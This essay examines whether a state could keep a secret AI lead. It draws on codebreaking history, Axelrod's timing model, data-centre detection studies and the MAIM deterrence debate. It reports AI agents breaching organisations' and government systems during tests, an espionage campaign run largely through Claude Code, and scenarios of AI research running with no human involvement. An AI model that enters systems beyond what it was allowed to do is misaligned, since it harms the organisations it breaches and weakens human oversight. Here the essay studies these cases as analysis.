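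An active use of AI had therefore gone unreported for 12 weeks, although nobody had designed it to be secret. This counts against the assumption that active use soon becomes known. The evidence is weaker for valuable targets, since the portal held aggregate statistics and a defence ministry would presumably watch its systems more closely.

The Anthropic and Google cases add less. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta also disclosed intrusions during testing in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The Google case rests on a short passage in bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report on the Medicare case. The report says Google's Gemini entered three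 companies' systems and calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's incidents began a month earlier, so the Google case deserves some caution.

### What accidents can't tell us

All these incidents were accidents at companies that later disclosed them. Nobody had ordered the agents to avoid notice or prepared a cover story, as an intelligence agency would have, so the incidents probably make secret AI operations look easier to detect than they would be.

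The companies also had reasons to investigate and own up, including customers, regulators and, in OpenAI's case, a possible share sale. A state hiding a programme would have reasons to keep quiet. Without OpenAI's help, Hugging Face would have had to rely on its own investigators, outside specialists and law enforcement. No one knows whether they would eventually have found the culprit, because OpenAI identified itself five days after the first public report.

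There may also be incidents that nobody has found or disclosed. Anthropic's head of safeguards told a parliamentary hearing in October that, after the Hugging Face attack, the company searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026). Such a search is useful, but outsiders depend on the company to do it well and report it honestly.

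OpenAI says it now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this let it notify the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another improper access. That is much faster than 84 days, but the warning still came from the model's owner.

In November the Australian government accepted recommendations to make AI companies report such incidents immediately. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that until then companies could choose whether to disclose them. The government plans to write this duty into law in 2027. It should help with accidents at commercial laboratories, but a foreign intelligence agency will not report its own incidents.

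### A spy on someone else's service

One deliberate campaign shows how much more an AI provider can see than the victims can. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity by users of Claude, and in November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for 80–90% of the work, and that Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

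Anthropic could see that the attackers were using AI because they were sending their instructions to its own service. A victim, with only the traces on its own computers, would have had to infer this. Anthropic also knew what the model could do because it had built and tested it. Its records of what the users asked for could help identify them, though its attribution is still one company's judgement, and outsiders cannot check all the evidence behind it.

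There have been other cases of misuse. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 case labels under Anthropic's September 2026 report on the subject. Anthropic had some way of seeing the activity in all of them, so the count gives little evidence of what attackers do with models they run themselves.

No provider has this view of a state that runs its own model on its own computers. The state doesn't need the best model, since anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model privately. Hugging Face did this in July when it analysed the break-in with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, partly because commercial models had refused the work. It noted that this kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside its own systems. An attacker who runs a model privately keeps its data inside its own systems in the same way.

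The espionage campaign is poor evidence of what Chinese state hackers could do with models of their own. They may have used Claude because they had nothing better, or because using a commercial tool let them keep a better model in reserve. Anthropic could not see whether they had other models.

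## One target or many: what generality does to secrecy

Whether a state keeps its best AI model in reserve depends partly on what it would lose if others found out. A broken cipher exposes one system's traffic, and the victim can end the exposure by changing the system, so Britain stood to lose Ultra as soon as the Germans accepted that Enigma was broken. The objection assumes that a general AI capability is different because it has many uses, such as translating, planning and finding software flaws, and would keep working after every rival had heard of it. If that is right, codebreakers have a much stronger reason to stay silent than the owners of AI models do, and their success at keeping secrets is a poorer guide to AI.

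### What a victim can change

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) contrasts weapons that still work when the enemy learns about them, such as a new tank, with clandestine capabilities, which lose much of their value once the adversary knows of them. One of its examples is an alleged American ability to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. North Korea could nullify this ability by repairing the flaws it exploits. The ability to read an enemy's cipher is clandestine in the same sense, since the enemy can replace the cipher.

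But a break of a shared standard such as RSA or AES would be much broader than the premise suggests, and differential cryptanalysis worked on many ciphers. Flaws in popular software are just as broad. Someone who finds one in Chrome or Firefox can use it against anyone who has not installed the patch.

Victims also can't always change their systems quickly. Replacing a shared standard can take a decade or more. Software repairs are faster, but *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites research showing that about 30% of published flaws remained unpatched after a month. An agency whose attack on a shared standard became public could therefore go on reading careless targets' messages for years. It would probably lose access to the best-defended governments first, which are often the ones it most wants to read.

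An attack on a shared standard works against many targets, but its owner can use it only to read messages or forge signatures. A general model can do unrelated jobs, and many of them don't depend on a mistake by an adversary. North Korea can repair its missiles, but doing so doesn't stop another country from using a model to plan a campaign or design a better sensor, so this part of the premise holds.

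But much of what an AI model produces can lose its value as easily as a broken cipher. If a model finds a flaw in a ministry's software, the ministry can fix it as soon as it notices, leaving only the model's ability to find another. Such flaws were plentiful even before people used AI to look for them. Axelrod and Iliev report more than 400 serious problems in Firefox and more than 800 in Chrome between 2009 and 2012.

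A codebreaking agency can also keep working after it loses access to a cipher, because its mathematicians and machines can turn to the next one. The objection rests on comparing a single break with a whole AI system, but a break is better compared with a software flaw, and an AI system with an agency. This makes the difference between codebreaking and AI smaller, though a new cipher can still stop an agency from reading messages for a long time. When the U-boats in the Atlantic adopted a four-rotor Enigma in February 1942, Bletchley could not read their main key for about ten months.

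### More people and more explanations

A tool with many uses tends to have many users. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it away in a year, independently of the others. The chance that the secret lasts the year is about 95% if fifty people know it, and about 14% if 2,000 do. These invented figures exaggerate the danger from ordinary users, because a translator, for example, can find the new software excellent without learning that no rival has anything like it.

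The people who build the model know how it was made, and many of them want recognition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publication builds their reputations. Companies that want the best recruits therefore have a reason to be open. This incentive has weakened, since companies now keep more of their methods secret, but codebreaking agencies have rarely had to compete for staff by letting them publish.

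Bostrom also pointed out that successful basic AI research usually produces techniques useful for a wide range of tasks. A company that finds a better way to train models can therefore sell the result in many markets, and it gives up those sales if it stays silent. Someone who finds a weakness in a cipher has only a few possible buyers, and most of them would want to keep it secret.

Keeping a general tool secret inside a government also limits its use. The US Defense Department protects its most sensitive projects through special access programmes, which only a short list of people may know about. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many players know nothing of the systems involved. One organiser called such systems "magic pixie dust", because players had to trust that they existed and would work. Ultra suffered less from this problem, because a commander could act on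 a U-boat's position without knowing where it came from. But planners who have never heard of a general model cannot think of new uses for it. A small team could run the model and send out its answers as the work of human analysts, much as Hut 3 sent out decrypts, but then it would be used only for questions the team thought to ask.

Secrecy can also leave a weapon untested, and Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's later work in *Article Review 145*, warns that a weapon nobody has practised with may disappoint in battle. The owner of an AI model can largely avoid this problem by using the model daily on internal work, just as Bletchley practised on real traffic.

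Generality also helps hide a capability, because it gives outsiders more possible explanations for what they see. *Dual Use Deception*, an article in *International Organization*, contrasts niche technologies such as long-range rockets with those used throughout the armed forces and the civilian economy. When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, as with a long-range rocket that can deliver a warhead or launch a satellite, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to verify limits on it. An unusually good trade agreement or chip design might come from a secret AI or equally from talented people.

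Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 1% chance that a state has a secret AI lead. The state then has 20 modest successes in different fields, each 1.2 times as likely if the lead is real. An official in the rival government who hears of two of them should raise that estimate to about 1.4%. An analyst who hears of all 20 should raise it to about 28%, if the successes are independent. A state can therefore hide a general capability much more easily from a government whose ministries do not share such reports than from one that collects them in one place.

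The owner can also choose the least conspicuous of the AI's many uses. Bostrom mentions that someone who has an idea to himself even briefly can profit by trading on it, for instance if he is the first to know that a technology likely to move markets has become feasible. Buying shares is an active use and leaves a record, but it looks like any other purchase. A codebreaker has less choice, because he can act only on what the messages contain. However, an owner who limits himself to inconspicuous uses loses some of the benefit of a general tool.

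### When states show what they have

The title of *Invisible Doomsday Machines* refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but tells no one. The device cannot deter attackers who don't know it exists. Real governments with clandestine capabilities face the same problem. A government that hides a capability preserves its military value but cannot use it to deter. If the government claims to have the capability without proving it, the adversary may not believe the claim, and if it proves the claim, the adversary may learn enough to respond.

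Scholars had mostly thought that states gain little by revealing secret capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that revealing them can benefit a state in a long peacetime competition, depending partly on the capability and the adversary. A state should be more willing to reveal a capability if it is less unique, meaning the state could more easily get the same result by other means, and if the adversary is likely to struggle to counter it.

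Two of their short cases concern electronic secrets. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about it. The ability to intercept them was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were a slow bureaucracy, for which changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive. By contrast, the United States concealed CANOPY WING, an alleged programme to interfere with Soviet military command, because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily. The evidence for that programme comes from East German intelligence sources, so it deserves some caution.

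Their main evidence is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the US Navy tracked them very well and hid its success for fear that the Soviets would build quieter boats. A spy ring revealed it to them anyway, and the United States took years to regain part of its lost tracking ability. The introduction to a history by Cote dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s. American officials were less secretive about their aims. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst could have inferred from official statements that the submarines were targets.

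The submarine case fits the theory, but it is a single long case, and the people who proposed the theory chose and interpreted it. It is also hard to tell how much the American statements achieved, since, according to the 1986 study, the Soviets might have assumed the same thing without them.

Holmes argues that a state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding the technical details. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked, while allegedly feeding them false information about how. By 1988 the CIA had seen no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. OpenAI similarly showed what o1 could do but withheld technical details for commercial reasons.

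An adversary who cannot counter a capability may still copy it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog discussed this risk, known as technological diffusion, in a 2020 response to Green and Long, who replied in the same exchange, titled *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*. A state might be right that its adversary has no countermeasure and still lose by revealing a capability, because the adversary or a third country builds its own. Buchanan (2016) describes how governments and other groups borrow cyber techniques that someone else pioneered. One could answer, in Green and Long's defense, that partial disclosure reduces this risk, as it seems to have done with stealth, but that answer is weaker where a rival mainly needs to know that the method works.

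For codebreaking, the theory and the criticism both favour concealment. A break of an adversary's main cipher is hard to replace, and the adversary can usually counter it easily by changing ciphers. Copying matters less, because the adversary has no use for an attack on his own old cipher. If the cipher is a shared standard, though, publicising the break could also help other attackers. The same reasoning applies to a software flaw that an AI model has found.

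For a general AI model, both considerations in the theory favour showing it. No repair will protect a rival from better planning or faster research, and an owner who has trained one such model can train another. The main reason to hide the model is diffusion, because even a rival who learns only that a method works, as DeepSeek did from o1, knows where to direct its computing power. An owner who wants the benefits of showing a model without helping rivals copy it will advertise what it can do and hide how it works, as leading AI companies mostly do. This keeps the method secret but reveals that the lead exists, and the analogy with codebreaking depends on keeping the lead's existence secret.

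A government without customers feels less commercial pressure, but it has political reasons to reveal a lead. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, warns that rivals unaware of a secret capability may become overconfident and even start a war they would otherwise have avoided. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), use a mathematical model of crises to show that a state might reveal a new weapon instead of applying direct military pressure, to restrain a rival who keeps escalating, or to make up for setbacks in a distant war. A secret AI lead might therefore last only until the first serious crisis.

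Rivals may not believe a government that announces a lead in AI. Mahnken suggests that the United States could hint at breakthroughs it has not made, or show off abandoned projects so that competitors waste money on defences. If governments do this, rivals will have some doubts about even an honest claim. A government could prove its lead by letting outsiders test the model or by publishing results they can check, but either would also show competitors which lines of research work.

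### How often should the owner use it?

A government that conceals a capability must still choose when to risk it by using it. Robert Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) treats this choice as the same problem for cracked codes, double agents and new weapons. Axelrod and Iliev later adapted the method to cyber conflict, where using a software flaw may alert the target and make the flaw useless later.

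In their version, the owner learns each year how much is at stake, *s*, but does not know what future years will bring. He picks a threshold *T* and uses his resource only when *s* is at least *T*. The value of the resource to him, *V*, is

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)(*G*(*T*) + *wSV*) + (1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*))*wPV*

Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) is the probability that a year's stakes reach the threshold, and *G*(*T*) is the average gain when they do. The discount factor *w* is the value today of a unit of gain next year. *S*, which Axelrod and Iliev call stealth, is the probability that the resource will still work next year if the owner uses it now. *P*, persistence, is the same probability if he leaves it alone. The first term covers the years in which he uses the resource and the second covers the years in which he waits. Solving for *V* gives

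*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*G*(*T*) / [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*w*(*P* − *S*)]

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and *w* and *P* are both 0.9. Let *S* be 0.1 for a broken cipher, because acting on it will probably lead the enemy to change it, and 0.85 for a general AI model, which keeps working after discovery. These values are invented. With a threshold of 4, the codebreaker acts in half of all years and gains 5 on average when it acts, so *V* is 2.5/(0.19 + 0.36), or about 4.5. The table gives *V* for every threshold, along with a middle case.

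| Use when stakes are at least | *S* = 0.1 | *S* = 0.5 | *S* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every year) | 3.8 | 6.4 | **14.9** |
| 2 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 4.5 | **7.0** | 13.6 |
| 4 | **4.5** | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.1 |

The codebreaker does best by waiting for stakes of 4 or more, although a threshold of 3 is almost as good. The owner of the AI model does best by using it every year, and it is worth more than three times as much to him as the broken code is to the codebreaker.

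The name "stealth" is misleading here, because *S* measures whether a resource survives use, and a resource can survive either because nobody notices it or because noticing it does no good. A general AI model may have a high *S* for the second reason. Its owner then has little to lose from exposure and good reason to use it often, which gives rivals many chances to see its effects. A codebreaker's resource has a low *S*, so he is patient about using it, and this helps to keep it secret. On these assumptions, the specificity premise supports the objection. AI leads would come to light more often than broken ciphers even if they were no harder to hide, because their owners would take less trouble to hide them.

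The result depends on how the stakes vary. Axelrod and Iliev note that the most important international events matter far more than typical ones, and illustrate this by replacing the die's values with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same *w*, *P* and *S*, the codebreaker should then wait for stakes of 16 or 32. The owner of the AI model should also wait, but only for stakes of at least 4, and he gains almost nothing by ignoring the 2.

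Breaking a standard that many targets share gives a codebreaker a further reason to be patient. A codebreaker with one target sees the highest stakes in one year out of six. If he can read ten targets whose stakes vary independently, at least one of them will offer the highest stakes in about 84% of years. He can therefore wait for an excellent opportunity, and he should, because a careless action against one target could end his access to the other nine. Contrary to the premise, this kind of breadth makes secrecy easier to keep.

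The most questionable assumption is that an AI capability survives exposure. The model would still run, but a rival might sabotage the data centre or start a crash programme, and the owner's government might restrict the model's use. Any of these would lower *S*, because the owner would have a smaller advantage the following year. If *S* falls to 0.5, the best threshold rises to 3 and the value drops by more than half, to 7.0. With these numbers, using the model every year is the best policy only if *S* is above about 0.82. An owner who thinks each use lowers his chances next year by more than about eight percentage points should therefore start rationing it.

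One of Axelrod and Iliev's cases shows how a broad advantage can weaken when its use prompts rivals to build alternatives. In 2010 China controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. After Japan detained a Chinese trawler captain near some disputed islands, China halted the exports, and Japan released him within three days. China never admitted a political motive, but the timing left little doubt. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China would have done better to save this power for a bigger dispute. A state that openly uses an AI lead in a minor dispute could likewise prompt its rivals to invest in their own AI. But the comparison is imperfect, because those countries had neglected a supply they could rebuild, whereas AI developers in several countries are already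 trying hard to catch up.

That effort also affects *P*. A value of 0.9 means an unused lead has a 90% chance of surviving each year, which seems optimistic when open models trail closed ones by months. If *P* is 0.5 and *S* is 0.45, the AI model is worth about 5.9, not far above the broken cipher's 4.5, and its owner still does best by using it every year. An owner who expects rivals to catch up soon gains little by waiting. Owners of short leads therefore tend to use them often, which gives outsiders more effects to notice.

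The makers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably felt the same pressure. The worm relied on four unpublished software flaws, any of which someone might have found and repaired. Axelrod and Iliev think this risk explains why the makers seem to have used the worm as soon as they could, though the makers also designed it so carefully that it escaped detection for 17 months.

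Many other hidden flaws once lasted much longer. Researchers found that only 3–5% of the flaws discovered in Chrome and Firefox were independently rediscovered over three years. If secretly held flaws were equally hard to rediscover, each had a 98–99% chance of going a year without being rediscovered. That estimate is probably too high today, because AI models now search the same software, and separate teams using different companies' models attacked HAWK within months of each other. Axelrod and Iliev's formula implies that when more people search for flaws, anyone holding a secret one should use it sooner and for smaller gains. Agencies that used to save an attack for a crisis may therefore have to take more risks that could expose it.

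## Computing sites, people and ideas as signs of a hidden advance

Even a state that never uses its AI lead against anyone has to build it. Clifford Cocks could work out his cipher in his head, but a frontier model requires chips, electricity, buildings and staff. Outsiders can look for these before the model has done anything, and can learn a good deal about how much computing power a rival has, but much less about what the rival can do with it.

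### Finding the building

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before outsiders fail to find it. The paper is meant to inform a future treaty on AI, but an intelligence agency searching for a secret project has the same problem. The paper measures sites in H100-equivalents, a unit of AI computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses roughly 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. Removing this heat requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd next to a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100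 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite detection is reliable for sites above 10 MW but poor for smaller ones.

The evidence for that threshold is thin. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres from their appearance. The program detected every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Since the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single public analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

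Electricity records can narrow the search if the power companies cooperate, but a hostile state's companies will not do so willingly. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and there are already between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, probably more. A much larger site is easier to pick out, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW.

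Outsiders can also estimate how many of the most advanced chips exist, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of them and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. Epoch AI also used permits, company documents and satellite images to find the buildings that house about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a broader search would find more.

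Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million chips to China and the rest to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough and generous upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. By Scher and Thiergart's figure, a million H100s in one place would draw 1,300 MW, more than many nuclear reactors produce.

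All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if somebody is, outsiders cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They call this part of their analysis under-investigated. They also leave out consumer graphics chips, which gamers buy in large numbers and which can run some AI work.

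### A better method in the same building

Whether a site of 10,000 chips matters depends on what its owner could train there. The time a training run takes is

time = operations needed / (number of chips × speed of each × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of that speed. The hidden site's 10,000 chips would then perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI needed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The site could do that in about 58 days. For Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, the estimate is 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That would take the site about four years, and the model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

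Now suppose the owner has found a method that gives the same result with a tenth of the operations. The Grok 4 run then takes about 145 days. The building, its cooling equipment and its electricity use stay the same, so a better method can make a site more capable without changing anything a satellite can photograph.

A tenfold gain would be large, but the field has made gains of this size in a few years. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, so a tenfold gain equals a little over two years of ordinary progress. But much of that progress came from published methods, which helped everybody, so only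 an unpublished gain would put its owner ahead.

The calculation also overstates what the hidden site could achieve, because it counts a single successful run and leaves out the experiments needed to find the method and the computing power needed to use the model afterwards. DeepSeek, for example, reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, but said that this excluded earlier research. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Rivals would also keep adding computing power. According to the RAND study, the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued and the hidden site stayed the same size, rivals' extra chips would cancel a tenfold advantage in about 17 months.

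An owner whose data centre is already widely known is in a better position, because he has only his methods to hide. Suppose a rival government can establish that he has between 50,000 and 100,000 chips, but knows only that his methods are between one and ten times as efficient as the published ones. His chips could then be doing the work of 50,000 to a million chips using published methods. More satellite photographs might narrow the estimate of his chips, but would leave the tenfold uncertainty about his methods.

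### Ideas that fit into a conversation

To resolve that uncertainty, a rival has to learn about the method from a person, a document or a computer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out six characteristics of an algorithmic insight. Size, access (how many people need to know it), medium (where people keep it) and observability (whether outsiders can infer it from the system's behaviour) affect how hard it is to protect. Transferability and shelf life affect how much it is worth to a thief. The same characteristics can describe a codebreaking method.

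| Characteristic | AI algorithmic insight | Method of breaking a cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Size | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | Often a few pages of mathematics, sometimes with special machines |
| Access | Sometimes a small research team, often many engineers | The analysts who use it, but not the people who read the decrypts |
| Medium | Code, documents, slides, trained models and memory | Papers, programs, machines and memory |
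| Observability | From almost invisible, for some training tricks, to obvious | None in passive use, but sometimes visible in a forgery or a cipher's design |
| Transferability | Often useful for many models and tasks | From one cipher to a whole family of them |
| Shelf life | Weeks to years, until others find it or something better | Until others find it or the target changes its cipher |

Ideas in AI and codebreaking are much alike in size. The RAND study found no strong link between an AI insight's value and how easy it is to defend, though this finding rests on expert judgement rather than measurement. Its example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which someone could give away in a phone call. Differential cryptanalysis is also easy to explain to a mathematician, yet it stayed secret for more than 15 years after IBM's designers knew of it. A compact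 idea can therefore stay secret for a long time if the people who know it keep quiet.

Codebreaking and AI differ more clearly in who needs access to the secret method. Commanders who read decrypts did not need to know how codebreakers had solved the key, but a new training method may have to go into code that many engineers at an AI company write, test and repair. Each of those engineers would then know part of the secret or have it on a laptop.

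Training methods and codebreaking methods also differ in how long they stay useful. A rival could make a codebreaking method useless by changing his cipher. He cannot disable a better training method, but he can copy it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen method can be worth more than a stolen model because the thief can use it for every later model he trains, though he still needs the chips, data and engineers to do so. By contrast, a thief who learned how Bletchley broke Enigma could have read German messages without building anything as large as a frontier data centre.

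### What people give away

The RAND study drew on 20 experts in AI research and security, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately. They judged how feasible various kinds of theft would be for attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. The workshop participants consistently put human sources at the top of their list, including employees who let something slip in casual conversation or at a conference. These are a small group's opinions about what could happen, not a count of what has happened. But they agree with Aschenbrenner's complaint about San Francisco parties, and the reasoning behind them is sound, because someone can steal an idea that takes two minutes to explain without copying a huge file.

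A well-placed human source can also reveal an advance that photographs cannot show. An engineer might tell a foreign agent that her company has a new method and roughly how much it helps, even if she does not understand how it works. The agent's government would then know of the lead without being able to copy the method.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews can add confidence that no secret AI project exists. These methods can do little more than that, because a government that hears nothing from its sources may just have the wrong sources. Small sites are also harder to learn about this way because fewer people work at them.

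Companies and states can reduce the number of people who could talk. The RAND study's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of the secret they need. Against the most capable foreign agencies, according to the study, a developer might need isolated buildings, government vetting and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to, and such measures would be expected to slow the work. They could also attract attention, because researchers at other companies would probably notice if several well-known colleagues stopped attending conferences and answering messages, even if they could not tell what those colleagues were working on.

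Intelligence agencies have long worked under such restrictions and have produced some remarkable inventions. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) offers an explanation using a mathematical model of a researcher and her manager. In an open agency, the manager will not approve a trial of a risky idea, because he would share the blame if it failed. In a secretive agency, the researcher can run the trial without telling him, at greater personal risk, and come to him once she has evidence that it works. Secrecy within the agency also limits what a foreign spy or a leaker can give away. Spending is hard to trace too, since agencies such as the CIA can spend some of their funds without saying what they are for.

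Their cases include CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite programme, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control, which became a scandal when it was exposed in the 1970s. They chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases don't show how often secret research succeeds. The theory also applies mainly to the early stage, when a few people are building prototypes and running laboratory tests. They note that as a project grows, even a secretive agency may share information widely to improve it.

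An AI project would probably follow the same course. A few researchers in a government laboratory might find a better training method using a small number of chips, and their discovery could be as hard to detect as Cocks's. Building a frontier model with it would require far more chips and a larger staff. Outsiders would have their best chance of noticing then, unless the government already had a large AI programme in which the new work would not stand out.

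### Could a rival see enough to threaten sabotage?

How much governments can see of one another's AI projects is now part of a dispute about deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will not let a rival become the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state sees a rival trying, they expect it to sabotage the project, with options ranging from covert interference and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make the attempt. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

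The scheme assumes that spying on a rival's project is relatively easy and that a large project is hard to hide. If a state cannot tell how far its rival has got, it does not know when to act, and the rival has less reason to fear that it will. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that large projects are hard to hide, a state could not secretly build a decisive lead the way Britain secretly read Enigma.

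Several critics think they are too optimistic about this. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that the scheme relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres. These may be poor guides to progress, because new algorithms, designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much. He says a government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that China was about to pull ahead, and attack. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and fail to act.

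Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to report, and that many laboratories at many sites are harder to watch than one. A state that expected sabotage would also try to look less advanced than it was. A government can use the same spying to learn how close its rival is and to steal the rival's methods, so the rival may find it hard to tell which purpose the spying serves.

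His main example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The example supports his point about algorithms, because an observer who looked only at DeepSeek's computing power would have underestimated the company. It is weaker evidence that AI progress is impossible to observe. DeepSeek had published one of R1's main ingredients almost a year earlier, so at least some of the surprise came from people who had not read or had not understood what was already public.

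An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point doubts the common assumption that a great power will recognise when a rival is nearing superintelligence, a problem it calls "threshold observability". *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticises MAIM's red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that nobody is currently trying very hard to hide their work. Developers use large, obvious data centres because these are efficient, but that could change if they were willing to give up some efficiency. He also doubts that governments would act on what they saw, since several countries have acquired nuclear weapons without anyone stopping them.

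Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and that security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to get in. They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. But they argue that any race for superintelligence carries this danger, even without their scheme, and that the scheme would reduce it by encouraging states to talk, agree on inspections and escalate in small steps.

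Their reply fits the evidence on hardware. The detection figures suggest that a rival could find most sites large enough to train the biggest current models. They are also right that abandoning the scheme would not make rivals' projects any easier to see. But by replying that poor visibility is a problem for everyone, they concede that a state may be unable to see an important advance in time, which is the point that matters for the analogy.

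Detection is hardest for the development Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter, which they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. From the outside, a data centre where models are designing their successors looks the same as one where they are answering customers' questions. Even Anthropic needed a large review of its own records to estimate how much of its research Claude was leading. A foreign government would have to get similar records through a spy or an intrusion, and then interpret them correctly.

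The chance of detection also depends on how long a recursion takes. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that one could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are for months to years. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so there is no direct evidence for either estimate. If it took years, a spy would have a reasonable chance of discovering it, as would anyone who noticed the owner's products improving unusually fast. If the owner released nothing for the first few months, only the spy would have that chance during those months.

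The threat of sabotage may encourage secrecy. An owner who could face a cyberattack on his data centre has more to gain from hiding his best model and showing a weaker one, whatever reasons he has for showing a lead. Mowshowitz similarly calls the rewards for secrecy immense. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat an attempt to harden a project and refuse inspection as a sign of hostile intentions. That might discourage some owners, but it works only against a project that somebody has already noticed.

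### What inspectors would need to see

To find out what a rival's models could do, a government would need access to the inside of the data centre or to people who worked there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks. One is to check that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large hidden collection of chips. The other is to check what the known data centres are being used for, including which models their owners have trained and how those models perform on tests.

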